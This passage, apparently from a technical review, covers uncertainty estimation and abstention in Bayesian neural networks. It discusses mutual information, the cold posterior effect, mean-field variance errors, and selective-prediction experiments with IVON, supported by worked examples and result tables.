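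This reply justifies mutual information as a measure of regret, but not as a general measure of ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues also object to calling the rest of the total uncertainty "noise". On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this part fell as they added training examples, although the noise in the photographs had not changed. Both parts are estimated from the same posterior, so a poorly informed posterior can get both wrong. When they reduced images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy dropped sharply, but mutual information mostly stayed very low. That may be correct as a measure of regret, because even an ideal predictor could do little with nine pixels, but a system that abstains only when mutual information is high would keep answering.

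Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. For example, a problem might have two kinds of input and a hidden fair coin. All the training examples are of the first kind, and their labels are random. Every input of the second kind has the same label, set by the hidden coin. The mutual information for an input of the second kind is still one bit after a million training examples, though a single label of the second kind would remove it. Input B in the two-weight regression was similar.

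Young distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from uncertainty that only a different source of data would reduce. Extra data can also increase mutual information, which rose by a quarter in one of Young's constructions as the training set grew from 2 to 32 examples.

One could object that "reducible" was always meant to include data from elsewhere. Young answers that many systems are built on the narrower meaning. For instance, some collect more examples of the usual kind when mutual information is high. This part of the criticism matters little for abstention, because Franc and Paplham's theorem holds whether or not more data would shrink the spread, and the regret relative to someone who knows the coin really is one bit.

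Young's results on ensembles are a bigger problem for rules based on spread. If training has a single best predictor and every network reaches it, their disagreement vanishes even though the true mutual information has not changed. In a noisy version of the coin example, the true mutual information was 0.53 bits, but the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. Each network had learned to forecast about 0.5, so a spread rule would answer, while a total-uncertainty rule would correctly abstain.

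That theorem applies to networks trained across many datasets to output the posterior predictive directly. Young separately analyses an ensemble trained on one fixed dataset, using a linear model with more weights than examples. The variance between its members is proportional to the variance of their random starting weights. If the starting weights have twice the standard deviation of the prior, the ensemble's variance is four times that of the exact posterior. The scale of the starting weights, an optimiser setting, therefore affects how often a system with a fixed threshold abstains. Rescaling all the starting weights does not change how the inputs rank by variance.

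### Why recalibration does not improve the order

A system can have the right kind of score and still accept the wrong inputs. Rabanser and Papernot measure the shortfall against a benchmark that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the benchmark's accuracy is 100% up to 80% coverage and then declines, reaching 89% (0.8/0.9) at 90% coverage. The selective classification gap is the benchmark's accuracy minus the system's accuracy at the same coverage. Five terms together bound it from above:

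| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Error rate of the best possible classifier on the accepted inputs |
| Approximation error | How much less accurate the actual classifier is than the best possible one on those inputs |
| Ranking error | Accuracy on the inputs it is most likely to get right, minus accuracy on the same number of inputs it accepts |
| Statistical noise | Sampling error from a finite test set, which halves when the test set is four times as large |
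| Residual slack | Effects of incomplete training, changes in the data, ties between scores and an imprecise threshold |

The definition of approximation error here follows the paper's description in words rather than its formula. The formula compares the probability that the classifier is right with the probability of the positive label, so for a correct "healthy" verdict on an eye with a 10% chance of disease, it gives an error of 0.8 instead of zero.

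The terms overlap, so they are not exact shares of the gap. Suppose a classifier is always right on half of the inputs and right 60% of the time on the other half, and no classifier could do better. At 50% coverage, a score that selects inputs at random gives an accuracy of 80%, for a gap of 20 points. The ranking error is 20 points. The Bayes noise is also 20 points, because the random selection includes noisy inputs, and perfect ranking would remove both.

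Recalibration cannot provide this ranking if it is monotone, meaning that it never puts a lower score above a higher one. Suppose a strictly increasing function φ replaces each score s(x) with φ(s(x)). Then for any two inputs,

φ(s(x₁)) > φ(s(x₂)) exactly when s(x₁) > s(x₂)

The 70% of inputs with the highest scores are therefore the same before and after recalibration, and so are those selected at any other coverage. Accuracy at each coverage and the gap don't change. Some methods, such as histogram binning, give many inputs the same new score, so the system must choose among them arbitrarily and loses any information in their original order.

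Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because it can change how inputs rank by confidence when there are more than two labels. In Rabanser and Papernot's three-label example, one input has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At temperature 1, the classifier is 57.6% confident about the first and 51.2% about the second. At temperature 3, its confidence is 41.1% and 42.8%. The first input loses more confidence because the higher temperature strengthens both of its competing labels, whereas the second input's main competing label was already almost level with the top one. Such swaps require a particular pattern of scores, so Rabanser and Papernot expect only small gains from them.

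Recalibration is still useful for Chow's rule, because it can make a confidence of 0.9 mean a 10% chance of error. Improving how the score ranks inputs requires information that the original score lacks. One way to look for that information is to train a second model to predict, from the input and the classifier's internal features, whether each answer will be right. If the second model predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence is ranking some inputs wrongly. Franc and colleagues propose building the score itself in a similar way, by fitting a regression to the classifier's losses. With enough data and a flexible enough regression, this method recovers the ranking that Chow's rule needs, without a prior or posterior over the classifier's weights.

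## Experiments on temperature, prior and approximate inference

In the two-weight regression, a posterior temperature of 1 gave spreads that matched the actual errors, and every other temperature made them too large or too small. In trained networks, however, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, 2020) reported the cold posterior effect, in which a sharpened posterior predicts better than the ordinary one.

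Their main experiment used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, in ten classes. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1. Their sampler works like ordinary training with random noise added at each step, so the weights keep moving instead of settling on one solution. The temperature T controls the noise. At T = 1 the sampler should draw weights from the ordinary posterior, and at T = 0 there is no noise, so it reduces to ordinary training. They saved 27 networks during the run and averaged their predictions.

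At T = 1, the averaged prediction was right on 88.2% of the test photographs. A single network from ordinary training got 92.2% right, so the Bayesian average made about one and a half times as many errors. Accuracy, log loss and calibration error all improved when T fell below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the average did better than both the average at T = 1 and the single network. A second network, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, did best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2.

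Wenzel and colleagues then listed eight earlier papers that had sharpened their posteriors, some by accident. Li and colleagues had done so in 2016 through a programming mistake, and Heek and Kalchbrenner had done so by counting each training example five times. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published network that performed well at T = 1.

### Looking for the fault

If the prior and likelihood are right and the posterior is exact, no temperature other than T = 1 should predict better on average. Cold posteriors did predict better, so at least one of these conditions had failed, and Wenzel and colleagues tested the sampler first. They generated data from small networks drawn from the prior, so T = 1 had to be best, and it was. On these networks their sampler also agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On CIFAR-10, they estimated that averaging infinitely many networks would reduce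 the log loss at T = 1 only from 0.358 to 0.341, which is still worse than the cold posteriors.

The prior looked worse, because a ResNet-20 drawn from it typically put almost all the CIFAR-10 photographs into the same few classes, and different draws favoured different classes. That is an implausible prior belief about photographs. Changing the variance of the prior did not remove the effect, and the effect was stronger in larger networks.

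Wenzel and colleagues also suspected that data augmentation was distorting the likelihood. During training, engineers randomly mirror and crop each photograph so that the network learns to ignore such changes. This usually improves accuracy, but the training loss is no longer the negative log-likelihood of the original data. Without augmentation, accuracy was highest at T ≈ 0.02, at 87.8%, compared with 87.1% at T = 1. The log loss was about the same at both temperatures. Wenzel and colleagues called this "slightly inconclusive", but they doubted that augmentation was the cause because the review classifier had never used it.

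### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and data augmentation

A year later, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior far more carefully in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised processors and used all the training data at every step. For CIFAR-10, they used 40,960 of the images without augmentation, and drawing 720 samples took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

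At T = 1, Izmailov and colleagues' Bayesian average was right on 89.6% of the test photographs, compared with 83.4% for a single ordinary network and 88.5% for an ensemble of 50. On the film reviews, they tried six temperatures between 0.03 and 10. T = 1 had the best accuracy and log loss, though colder posteriors had a slightly lower calibration error. The accuracy and log loss results suggest that the effect Wenzel and colleagues saw on reviews came from their sampler or its settings. Using Wenzel and colleagues' published code with its default settings, Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, where the original paper had reported 81%.

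The CIFAR-10 effect did reappear when they ran that code. They then switched augmentation on and off for two versions of the network, which differ in how they normalise the signals between layers:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

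Lowering the temperature improved results with data augmentation and worsened them without it. This is good evidence that augmentation causes most of the benefit of cooling on CIFAR-10, although the test covered only two temperatures and used a sampler that needs less compute than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

Giving up data augmentation is a poor remedy because, as *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) points out, augmentation often improves accuracy too much to go without. In the first experiment, a single ordinary network with augmentation reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 89.6% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo without it, though the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

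The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo average did unexpectedly poorly on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted versions of the test photographs. It was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 71.0% for a single ordinary network and 77.0% for the ensemble. In a smaller experiment with noisy handwritten digits, lowering T to 0.001 closed the gap with ordinary training. A posterior that is close to ideal at T = 1 on familiar photographs can therefore still benefit from a lower T on unfamiliar ones.

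### Why augmentation might call for cooling

Suppose training uses ten versions of each photograph. The training loss averages their log-probabilities, so the ten together count as one observation. If they were ten independent observations, the correct total would be ten times as large. Izmailov and colleagues think it may be reasonable to lower T for this reason. Wenzel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their own theory of augmentation, in which the number of training examples should stay the same. The right count is probably between one and ten. A mirrored photograph of a cat adds some information, because it shows that mirroring doesn't change the label, but less than a photograph of another cat would.

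In *Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks and the Cold Posterior Effect*, Nabarro and colleagues (2022) tried to give augmentation a proper likelihood by averaging the network's output probabilities over the augmented versions of a photograph before taking the logarithm. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) report in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that the cold posterior effect remained, although it was absent without augmentation. So the lack of a valid likelihood in the usual loss with augmentation does not fully explain the effect.

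Kapoor and colleagues argue that the standard likelihood understates how certain the labels are, and that augmentation makes this worse. Suppose that, before seeing the label of a training photograph, every set of probabilities for the C classes is equally plausible. After seeing the label once, the expected probability of the labelled class is only 2/(C + 1). With a likelihood weight of τ, it becomes

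(1 + τ)/(C + τ)

| Likelihood weight τ | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% |
| 10 | 55% | 10% |
| 100 | 92% | 50.5% |

Someone who trusts the labels would want a figure close to 100%. These figures are not predictions for an actual ResNet, because a real network's prior does not treat all class probabilities as equally plausible. But they show that an ordinary likelihood can leave a lot of doubt about an undisputed label. Kapoor and colleagues changed the likelihood to include the amount of label noise explicitly. At the ordinary temperature, this performed at least as well as a cold posterior.

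### Curated labels

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributes the certainty of the labels to the way people build datasets. The creators of CIFAR-10 told their labellers that wrongly including a photograph was worse than wrongly leaving one out, and then checked every label. In Aitchison's model, S labellers label each photograph independently, and the dataset keeps only photographs on which they all agree. If a single labeller would say "cat" with probability p, all S say it with probability p^S. Each label in the dataset then counts S times, equivalent to a likelihood weight of τ = S.

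Unlike the others, this explanation predicts that cooling should help less if the network learns from all the individual labels. About 50 labels each are available for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, so Aitchison trained on those photographs and tested on the usual training set. Cooling helped a great deal with one label per photograph but made little difference with all 50. Aitchison admits that this isn't surprising, since 50 labels make the likelihood 50 times as strong, but says that this is the point, because a Bayesian should use all the data.

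A test on galaxies leaves less room for other explanations. About 50 volunteers had classified each galaxy by shape. Aitchison made one dataset from the 12,500 galaxies on which the volunteers agreed most and another from 12,500 chosen at random. As the temperature fell, the test error fell by a factor of about three on the curated set but by only about 20% on the random one. On CIFAR-10, replacing some labels with random ones reduced the benefit of lowering the temperature, and with enough noise the best temperature was close to 1.

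The noise result also fits Kapoor and colleagues' explanation, since a model should be less certain when labels are noisy. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues more generally that a wrong prior or likelihood produces a cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it fits the data less closely than it should. If it overfits, sharpening it would not help.

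### Better priors

Wenzel and colleagues had called for better priors. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin and colleagues (2022) tried priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian, which allow a few weights to be very large. These priors improved predictions and reduced the effect in some networks. But Kapoor and colleagues note that the priors did not remove the effect from convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, when training used augmentation. Without augmentation, the effect that remained in Fortuin and colleagues' results on pictures of clothing changed accuracy by only about 0.25 percentage points.

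Izmailov and colleagues also found little difference between priors. On film reviews, a Gaussian, a mixture of two Gaussians and a heavier-tailed logistic prior all gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. Varying the width of the Gaussian over a wide range had little effect on accuracy.

The prior's width may still affect the spread. In the same experiments, the posterior standard deviation of most weights was close to that of the prior, so the data had hardly narrowed their distributions. Izmailov and colleagues also suggest that a wide prior makes individual networks very confident. For some test photographs, the probability of the correct class jumped between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from one sampled network to the next, while the average over networks stayed well calibrated. If they are right, widening the prior could turn within-network uncertainty into disagreement between networks and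 leave the average almost unchanged. A rule based on total uncertainty would then make nearly the same decisions, while a rule based on spread would abstain more often.

### Can a cold posterior be an honest one?

If a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a better model, using one doesn't mean giving up on Bayesian belief. Wilson and Izmailov made this argument by treating the sharpened likelihood as a new likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues objected that the probabilities in a likelihood must add up to one. Suppose a network gives a photograph an 80% probability of "cat" and 20% of "dog". Setting T = 1/2 squares these probabilities to 0.64 and 0.04, which add up to only 0.68. Dividing both by 0.68 would fix the total, but the total depends on the network's weights, so the division would also change the posterior.

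One can instead give the missing 0.32 to a third outcome that never occurs in the data. This reproduces the sharpened likelihood exactly, but Wenzel and colleagues considered it "entirely non-Bayesian" to assign probability to an outcome known to be impossible. In Aitchison's model the third outcome is possible, because it represents disagreement between two independent labellers. They both say "cat" with probability 0.64, both say "dog" with probability 0.04, and disagree with probability 0.32, in which case the photograph never enters the dataset.

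Raising a Gaussian prior to the power 1/T only multiplies its variance by T, so a cold posterior is the same as a posterior with a narrower prior and the likelihood raised to the power 1/T.

This is a good reply to the claim that any temperature other than 1 is incoherent, but it justifies only some temperatures. Aitchison suggests that each CIFAR-10 label may be equivalent to more than ten labellers agreeing. A temperature of 0.0001, which still worked well for Wenzel and colleagues, would require 10,000 labellers who all agreed. Aitchison warns that needing very strong cooling may indicate problems with the prior or the inference.

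The reply also depends on where the system will be used. In Aitchison's simulations, a likelihood weight close to S was best when both the training and test data left out cases on which labellers disagreed. When the test included those cases and scored the predicted probability of disagreement, the best weight stayed close to 1. An eye clinic can't leave out ambiguous cases, and the system should abstain on them. Choosing T on a curated test set could therefore make the system too confident for the clinic.

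Justifying a cold posterior requires evidence for the model under which it is exact, such as a record of how people chose the labels. The existence of such a model is not enough, because, as Wenzel and colleagues remark about a similar construction, one can obtain any desired posterior by reweighting the prior. Choosing the temperature with the best test score does not provide this evidence.

In *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (2024), Pitas and Arbel argue that temperature does more than repair a wrong prior or likelihood. If so, cooling may improve results by, for instance, correcting an error in the approximation to the posterior, and the improvement does not show that the sharpened model describes the data better.

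### Seven approximations compared

Cheng and colleagues compared seven approximations that are cheap enough for routine use. The methods produce spread in different ways:

- **Mean-field variational inference** fits a separate variance for each weight. They tested Bayes by Backprop, an older method, and the IVON optimiser.
- **The Laplace approximation** takes its spread from the curvature of the loss around one trained network. They treated the output as a linear function of the weights and ignored the correlations between weights.
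- **Particle methods** train several networks together. Each network moves towards a higher posterior probability while a repulsive force keeps it away from the others, so the spread depends partly on the range of that force. They tested Stein variational gradient descent and Wasserstein gradient descent, which calculate the force differently.
- **Function-space particle methods** push apart the networks' outputs instead of their weights, because two networks with very different weights can make the same predictions. They tested a version of each particle method.

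The experiments combined each method with four priors: a Gaussian and three with heavier tails (Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy). The networks classified handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. The temperature ranged from 1 down to 0.0000001, and every setting was repeated with three random seeds. The experiments left out data augmentation so that it could not cause the effect.

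For a given method and dataset, the four priors gave nearly the same results at every temperature. The main exception was Wasserstein gradient descent on the clothing pictures, where the priors differed somewhat on measures other than accuracy, but much less than the methods did.

| Method | Benefit from cooling | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | Large | Weakest, even at its best temperature |
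| Laplace | Mixed | Good log loss, poor calibration |
| Particle, in weight space | Small | Often as good as ordinary training or better |
| Particle, in function space | Slightly larger | Often as good as ordinary training or better |

The entry for the Laplace approximation is uncertain because Cheng and colleagues call its cold posterior effect "pronounced" in their results but describe it as mixed in their conclusion. The log loss and calibration error also jump at some temperatures, which they attribute to choosing the learning rate and batch size by accuracy alone.

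They recommend choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature, and only then working on the prior family. The evidence supports this order for predictions. Augmentation cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect, since the mean-field methods showed a large effect without augmentation.

The experiment provides less evidence about abstention. Cheng and colleagues changed only the shape of each prior and kept its scale fixed, but scale mattered in the two-weight regression, where raising the prior's standard deviation by 14% was enough to reverse the order of two inputs. They also scored only the averaged predictions and did not test whether the spread was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Their search for good settings was small, and they note that a different search might have improved some methods.

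They also had to explain why Fortuin and colleagues had earlier found that heavy-tailed priors helped. That study's main results came from a sampler, but its additional tests with mean-field inference also showed little sensitivity to the prior. A crude approximation may hide differences between priors that a better one would reveal.

### What the mean-field approximation does to spread

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that mean-field inference can overestimate the variance of predictions even though it makes the posterior over the weights too narrow, as textbooks usually warn. The paper analyses linear regression with a correct prior and noise variance, so any error had to come from the approximation.

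The two-weight regression shows how this happens. With all 99 measurements at (1, 0), as in the original example, the two weights are independent under the posterior and the mean-field fit is exact. If the measurements are instead at (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the axes, they determine the sum of the weights well but contain no information about the difference. The exact posterior then has a variance of 0.01 along the direction of the data and 1 across it.

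Each mean-field variance d is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances. The weights in this mean depend on the angle between each direction and the axes, and at 45 degrees they are equal:

1/d = 0.5/0.01 + 0.5/1 = 50.5

So d is about 0.0198 for both weights. It is small because it measures how far one weight can move while the other stays still, and that movement changes the sum, which the data have fixed. Equal and opposite changes to the weights would preserve the sum, but a mean-field fit cannot represent correlations between weights.

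Since both variances are equal, the fit gives the same spread to every input at a given distance from the origin:

| Posterior | Spread at a familiar input (0.71, 0.71) | Spread at an unfamiliar input (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.01 | 1 |
| Mean-field, T = 1 | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |
| Mean-field, T = 0.505 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean-field, T = 50.5 | 1 | 1 |

At T = 1, the spread is twice as large as it should be for the familiar input and about a fiftieth of what it should be for the unfamiliar one. Lowering T enough to correct the first spread also halves the second, to about a hundredth of what it should be. No choice of temperature, likelihood weight or prior variance can separate the two inputs, because each scales both spreads by the same factor. Tuning T on held-out data resembling the training set would give about 0.505 and make the system even more overconfident on unfamiliar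 inputs.

Mean-field inference can also rank inputs by uncertainty in the wrong order. For an input eight times as far out in the familiar direction, the exact spread is 0.64, compared with 1 for the unfamiliar input. The mean-field spreads are 1.27 and 0.0198 respectively, so a system that could abstain on only one of the two inputs would choose the wrong one at every temperature.

Odgers and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in linear regression when every weight has the same prior variance. The mean-field spread is at least as large as the exact one on average over inputs distributed like the training data, and at most as large on average over inputs equally likely to lie in any direction. The ratio of the mean-field spread to the exact spread, averaged over the posterior's principal directions, is always 1, so overestimates in some directions are offset by underestimates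 in others. Here the ratios are 1.98 and 0.02.

The error on familiar inputs grows with the number of weights. Suppose there are 1,024 weights and the data still lie along a single diagonal with an exact variance of 0.01. The 1,023 directions without data dominate the harmonic mean, so the mean-field variance is about 0.91. This is 91 times too large for a familiar input and close to the prior variance of 1, as if the model had learned almost nothing. A temperature of about 0.011 would match the exact variance for familiar inputs. Cooling can therefore improve predictions a great deal even when the prior and likelihood are exactly right, which supports Pitas and Arbel's view that temperature does more than correct for a wrong prior or likelihood.

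Odgers and colleagues found a similar pattern in real regression datasets, using models with 500 fixed features whose exact posteriors they could compute. The mean-field predictions came closest to the exact ones at temperatures below 1 when the test data resembled the training data. The best temperature was always higher, and often above 1, for test data outside the training range.

The same calculation applies to a Laplace approximation that ignores correlations, because in linear regression this approximation gives each weight exactly the mean-field variance. This may partly explain why Cheng and colleagues saw some benefit from cooling it, although their networks are not linear in their inputs and the posterior around a trained network is only roughly Gaussian.

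The evidence for neural networks is thinner. Odgers and colleagues used IVON to fit two networks to the same wavy curve, one with 16 units in each hidden layer and the other with 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the wider network's credible intervals were much wider in regions with data, as the theory suggests. They describe this as preliminary.

Izmailov and colleagues found that their mean-field network was more confident than the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo average on ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, although the linear theory suggests it should be too uncertain on familiar inputs. The theory assumes that the exact posterior has one Gaussian peak. A network's posterior has a much more complicated shape, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reaches regions of it that a single mean-field Gaussian does not, where it finds networks that disagree with each other.

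They also measured how closely cheaper methods reproduced the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predictions. The second column gives the share of test photographs that received the same label, and the third gives the average total variation distance between the predicted probabilities:

| Method | Same label | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Best of the cheaper samplers | 92.7% | 0.099 |
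| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The ensemble came closer than the mean-field method, although many people do not regard ensembles as Bayesian. On corrupted photographs, agreement fell to 79% for the ensemble and 75% for the mean-field method, so the choice of approximation affected predictions most on the inputs least like the training data.

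## Experiments on abstention, including medical images and shifted data

The experiments on cold posteriors evaluated a network's predictions on every input. A system that abstains also needs a score that ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. The strongest evidence that a learned posterior improves this ranking comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture, such as whether a pedestrian light shows "walk".

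Wieczorek and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, ViLT and BEiT-3, with the IVON optimiser and named the method Variational VQA. For each question they drew 64 networks from the posterior and averaged the networks' probabilities for each of the 3,129 possible answers. Their score was the highest average minus that answer's standard deviation. An answer with an average of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore scores 0.85 and ranks below one with an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.02, which scores 0.88.

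They compared this with the same models fine-tuned with AdamW, and with 64 runs of the AdamW models under Monte Carlo dropout. VQAv2 is a large collection of questions about photographs. In NLVR2, the model decides whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The table gives coverage at 1% risk, in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

| Model and dataset | AdamW | AdamW with dropout | IVON, mean weights only | IVON, average of 64 | IVON, average minus standard deviation |
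|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, VQAv2 | 10.6 | 16.6 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 19.7 |
| BEiT-3 base, VQAv2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 24.7 |
| BEiT-3 large, VQAv2 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 35.4 | 36.0 | 37.1 |
| BEiT-3 base, NLVR2 | 11.6 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 23.4 |
| BEiT-3 large, NLVR2 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 49.2 |

IVON with the new score had the highest coverage in every row. Accuracy differed by less than 1.2 percentage points between methods, so most of the gain came from better ranking.

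Subtracting the standard deviation raised coverage by 0.4 to 1.2 points, as the last two columns show, which is between 5% and 21% of the total gain over AdamW. The rest came from training with IVON and from averaging, both of which change the predicted probabilities. (For ViLT, the IVON averages also include dropout.) Subtracting the standard deviation helped more under a stricter risk limit. At 0.5% risk on NLVR2, it raised coverage from 10.6% to 15.4% for the base model and from 27.6% to 32.9% for the large one. At 5% risk, it made no consistent difference. It also gave no consistent benefit with dropout, and Wieczorek and colleagues suggest this may be because training does not learn dropout's spread.

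IVON's lead shrank in two further comparisons. Vector scaling, a recalibration method that can adjust each possible answer separately, raised coverage for the AdamW models by more than two points on VQAv2. With scaling applied to both AdamW and IVON, IVON's lead fell from 9.1 to 6.6 points for ViLT, from 6.1 to 4.4 for BEiT-3 base and from 4.9 to 3.3 for BEiT-3 large. For BEiT-3 large, an ensemble of three AdamW networks reached 37.0% coverage at 1% risk, almost matching IVON. At 5% risk, the ensemble answered more questions than IVON for both BEiT-3 models.

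### Questions about sounds

In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, Chen (2026) ran a similar test on multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. Chen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, which has three billion weights, on about 8,100 questions and compared IVON only with AdamW. The score was the highest answer probability, without subtracting a standard deviation.

The paper describes its coverage metric in two ways. Its methods section defines coverage at 1% risk as it is defined here, but its discussion of the results describes "abstaining from just 1% of the most uncertain predictions". Coverage would always be 99% under the second description, so the reported figures make sense only under the first.

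On the largest of the three test sets, with about 1,600 questions, coverage at 1% risk was 1.4% (about 22 questions) with AdamW, 17.9% with IVON's mean weights and 19.6% with the average of eight sampled networks. A few confident mistakes can determine coverage at this risk level, because a single error among fewer than 100 answers exceeds the 1% limit. Coverage at 5% risk is less sensitive to such mistakes, and was 51.4%, 66.1% and 67.1% respectively.

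Across all three test sets, about four-fifths of the gain at 1% risk came from the mean weights alone. IVON samples networks during training, so the posterior's width affects which mean weights it finds, but the system did not need to measure any spread when answering to get that part of the gain.

Chen also set λ, IVON's weight on the data, to ten million. With 8,100 training questions, this gives a posterior temperature of about 0.0008. Because the weight decay was zero, which amounts to a flat prior, the setting is equivalent to counting every question about 1,200 times. For the same curvature, it makes each weight's standard deviation 35 times smaller than in the ordinary posterior. Chen uses a large λ on small datasets to stabilise training and improve performance. Standard deviations set for that reason don't measure how uncertain the weights remain after training on 8,100 questions,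 even if the resulting system abstains well.

In the VQAv2 experiments, by contrast, Wieczorek and colleagues set λ to roughly the number of training examples, so their gains did not depend on a cold posterior.

### Better calibration with no better abstention

Running 64 sampled networks takes 64 times as much computation as running one. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) replace the sampling with Calibrated Variance Propagation, a single pass that computes a mean and a variance for every signal inside the network.

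Suppose a weight has mean 2 and variance 0.5, and it multiplies an independent signal with mean 3 and variance 1. The product has mean 6 and variance

(0.5 + 2²) × 1 + 0.5 × 3² = 9

The variance then affects later means. For example, a unit that turns negative inputs into zero outputs 0 when its input is exactly 0, but its average output is 0.40 when its input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The method uses such averages throughout the network, so uncertainty about the weights changes the predicted probabilities. An earlier method, Streamlining, approximates each unit with a straight line, and until the final layer its mean signals are the same as those computed from the mean weights alone.

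Both methods assume that signals are independent, and the resulting errors build up from layer to layer. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the variances at key layers by constants, which they choose to minimise log loss on held-out data.

Their results for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, separate calibration from abstention. Calibration error is in percentage points:

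| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Coverage at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | 87.2% | 4.64 | 52.8% |
| Mean weights with temperature scaling | 87.2% | 2.80 | 51.9% |
| Streamlining | 87.2% | 3.01 | 51.3% |
| Average of four samples | 87.5% | 1.99 | 56.0% |
| Calibrated Variance Propagation | 88.1% | 1.91 | 56.9% |

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error by 40%, but coverage fell by 0.9 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Propagating the learned variance reduced calibration error further and raised coverage by 4.1 points.

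NLVR2 gives a cleaner comparison because it has only two possible answers, so temperature scaling cannot change the ranking. Scaling reduced the calibration error from 5.92 to 1.21 but left coverage at 17.1%. Variance propagation had a slightly higher calibration error (1.27) but higher coverage (23.5%). For ViLT on VQAv2, the average of four samples was better calibrated than variance propagation (2.06 against 3.69) but had lower coverage (15.7% against 17.4%).

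Part of the gain on CIFAR-100 came from higher accuracy, because a model with fewer errors can answer more inputs within the same limit. The area under the risk-coverage curve gives a rough idea of how much. If a model has an error rate of e and ranks every right answer above every wrong one, the area is

e + (1 − e) log(1 − e)

This minimum is 0.0086 for the mean weights and 0.0074 for variance propagation, a difference of 0.0012. The measured area fell by 0.0026, from 0.0242 to 0.0216. Higher accuracy could account for a little under half of that improvement. The rest suggests a smaller ranking error, which is the part of the selective classification gap that rescaling does not fix.

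The posterior variances worked best when rescaled by fitted constants. For BEiT-3, the constant at the output layer was over 100 on NLVR2 and under 0.1 on VQAv2. Removing all the constants lowered average coverage at 1% risk over six tasks from 28.7% to 27.3% and nearly doubled the calibration error. The posterior variances thus contained useful information about which answers to trust, but their scale needed correcting against outcomes.

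The posteriors were also cold, and therefore narrower, in some tasks. On CIFAR-100, λ was five million for at most 50,000 training photographs, which gives a temperature of about 0.01. On NLVR2, λ was 100 million, far more than the number of training examples. The large constant at the output may partly undo the narrowing.

### Why IVON did badly in another comparison

By contrast, IVON was one of the two weakest methods in the comparison by Cheng and colleagues. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

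One possible explanation is that Variational VQA fine-tunes a pretrained model, which is already near a good solution, so a single Gaussian peak may describe the nearby alternatives quite well. A network trained from scratch could end up at any of many separate solutions, and a single peak covers only one. The results of Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues fit this explanation. At 1% risk, averaging four samples gave higher coverage than the mean weights for all four fine-tuned models, but lower coverage for the two models trained from scratch, on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. However, four samples may be too few. Chen found that using four or fewer could be worse than using none, and Shen and colleagues improved calibration on ImageNet by averaging 64.

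The two studies also tuned IVON differently. IVON needs a starting value for its curvature estimate, and Wieczorek and colleagues found that the best learning rate depends on it. For their three models on VQAv2, the best setting almost always had a learning rate and starting value whose product was 0.01. Cheng and colleagues tried two learning rates and did not search over starting values, so they may have missed good combinations.

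They also chose settings by validation accuracy, which can select a network that has already become worse at abstaining. Wieczorek and colleagues had noticed that coverage under strict risk limits starts to fall before accuracy does, so they stopped training when average coverage at 1% to 5% risk was highest. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues tuned IVON on the area under the risk-coverage curve.

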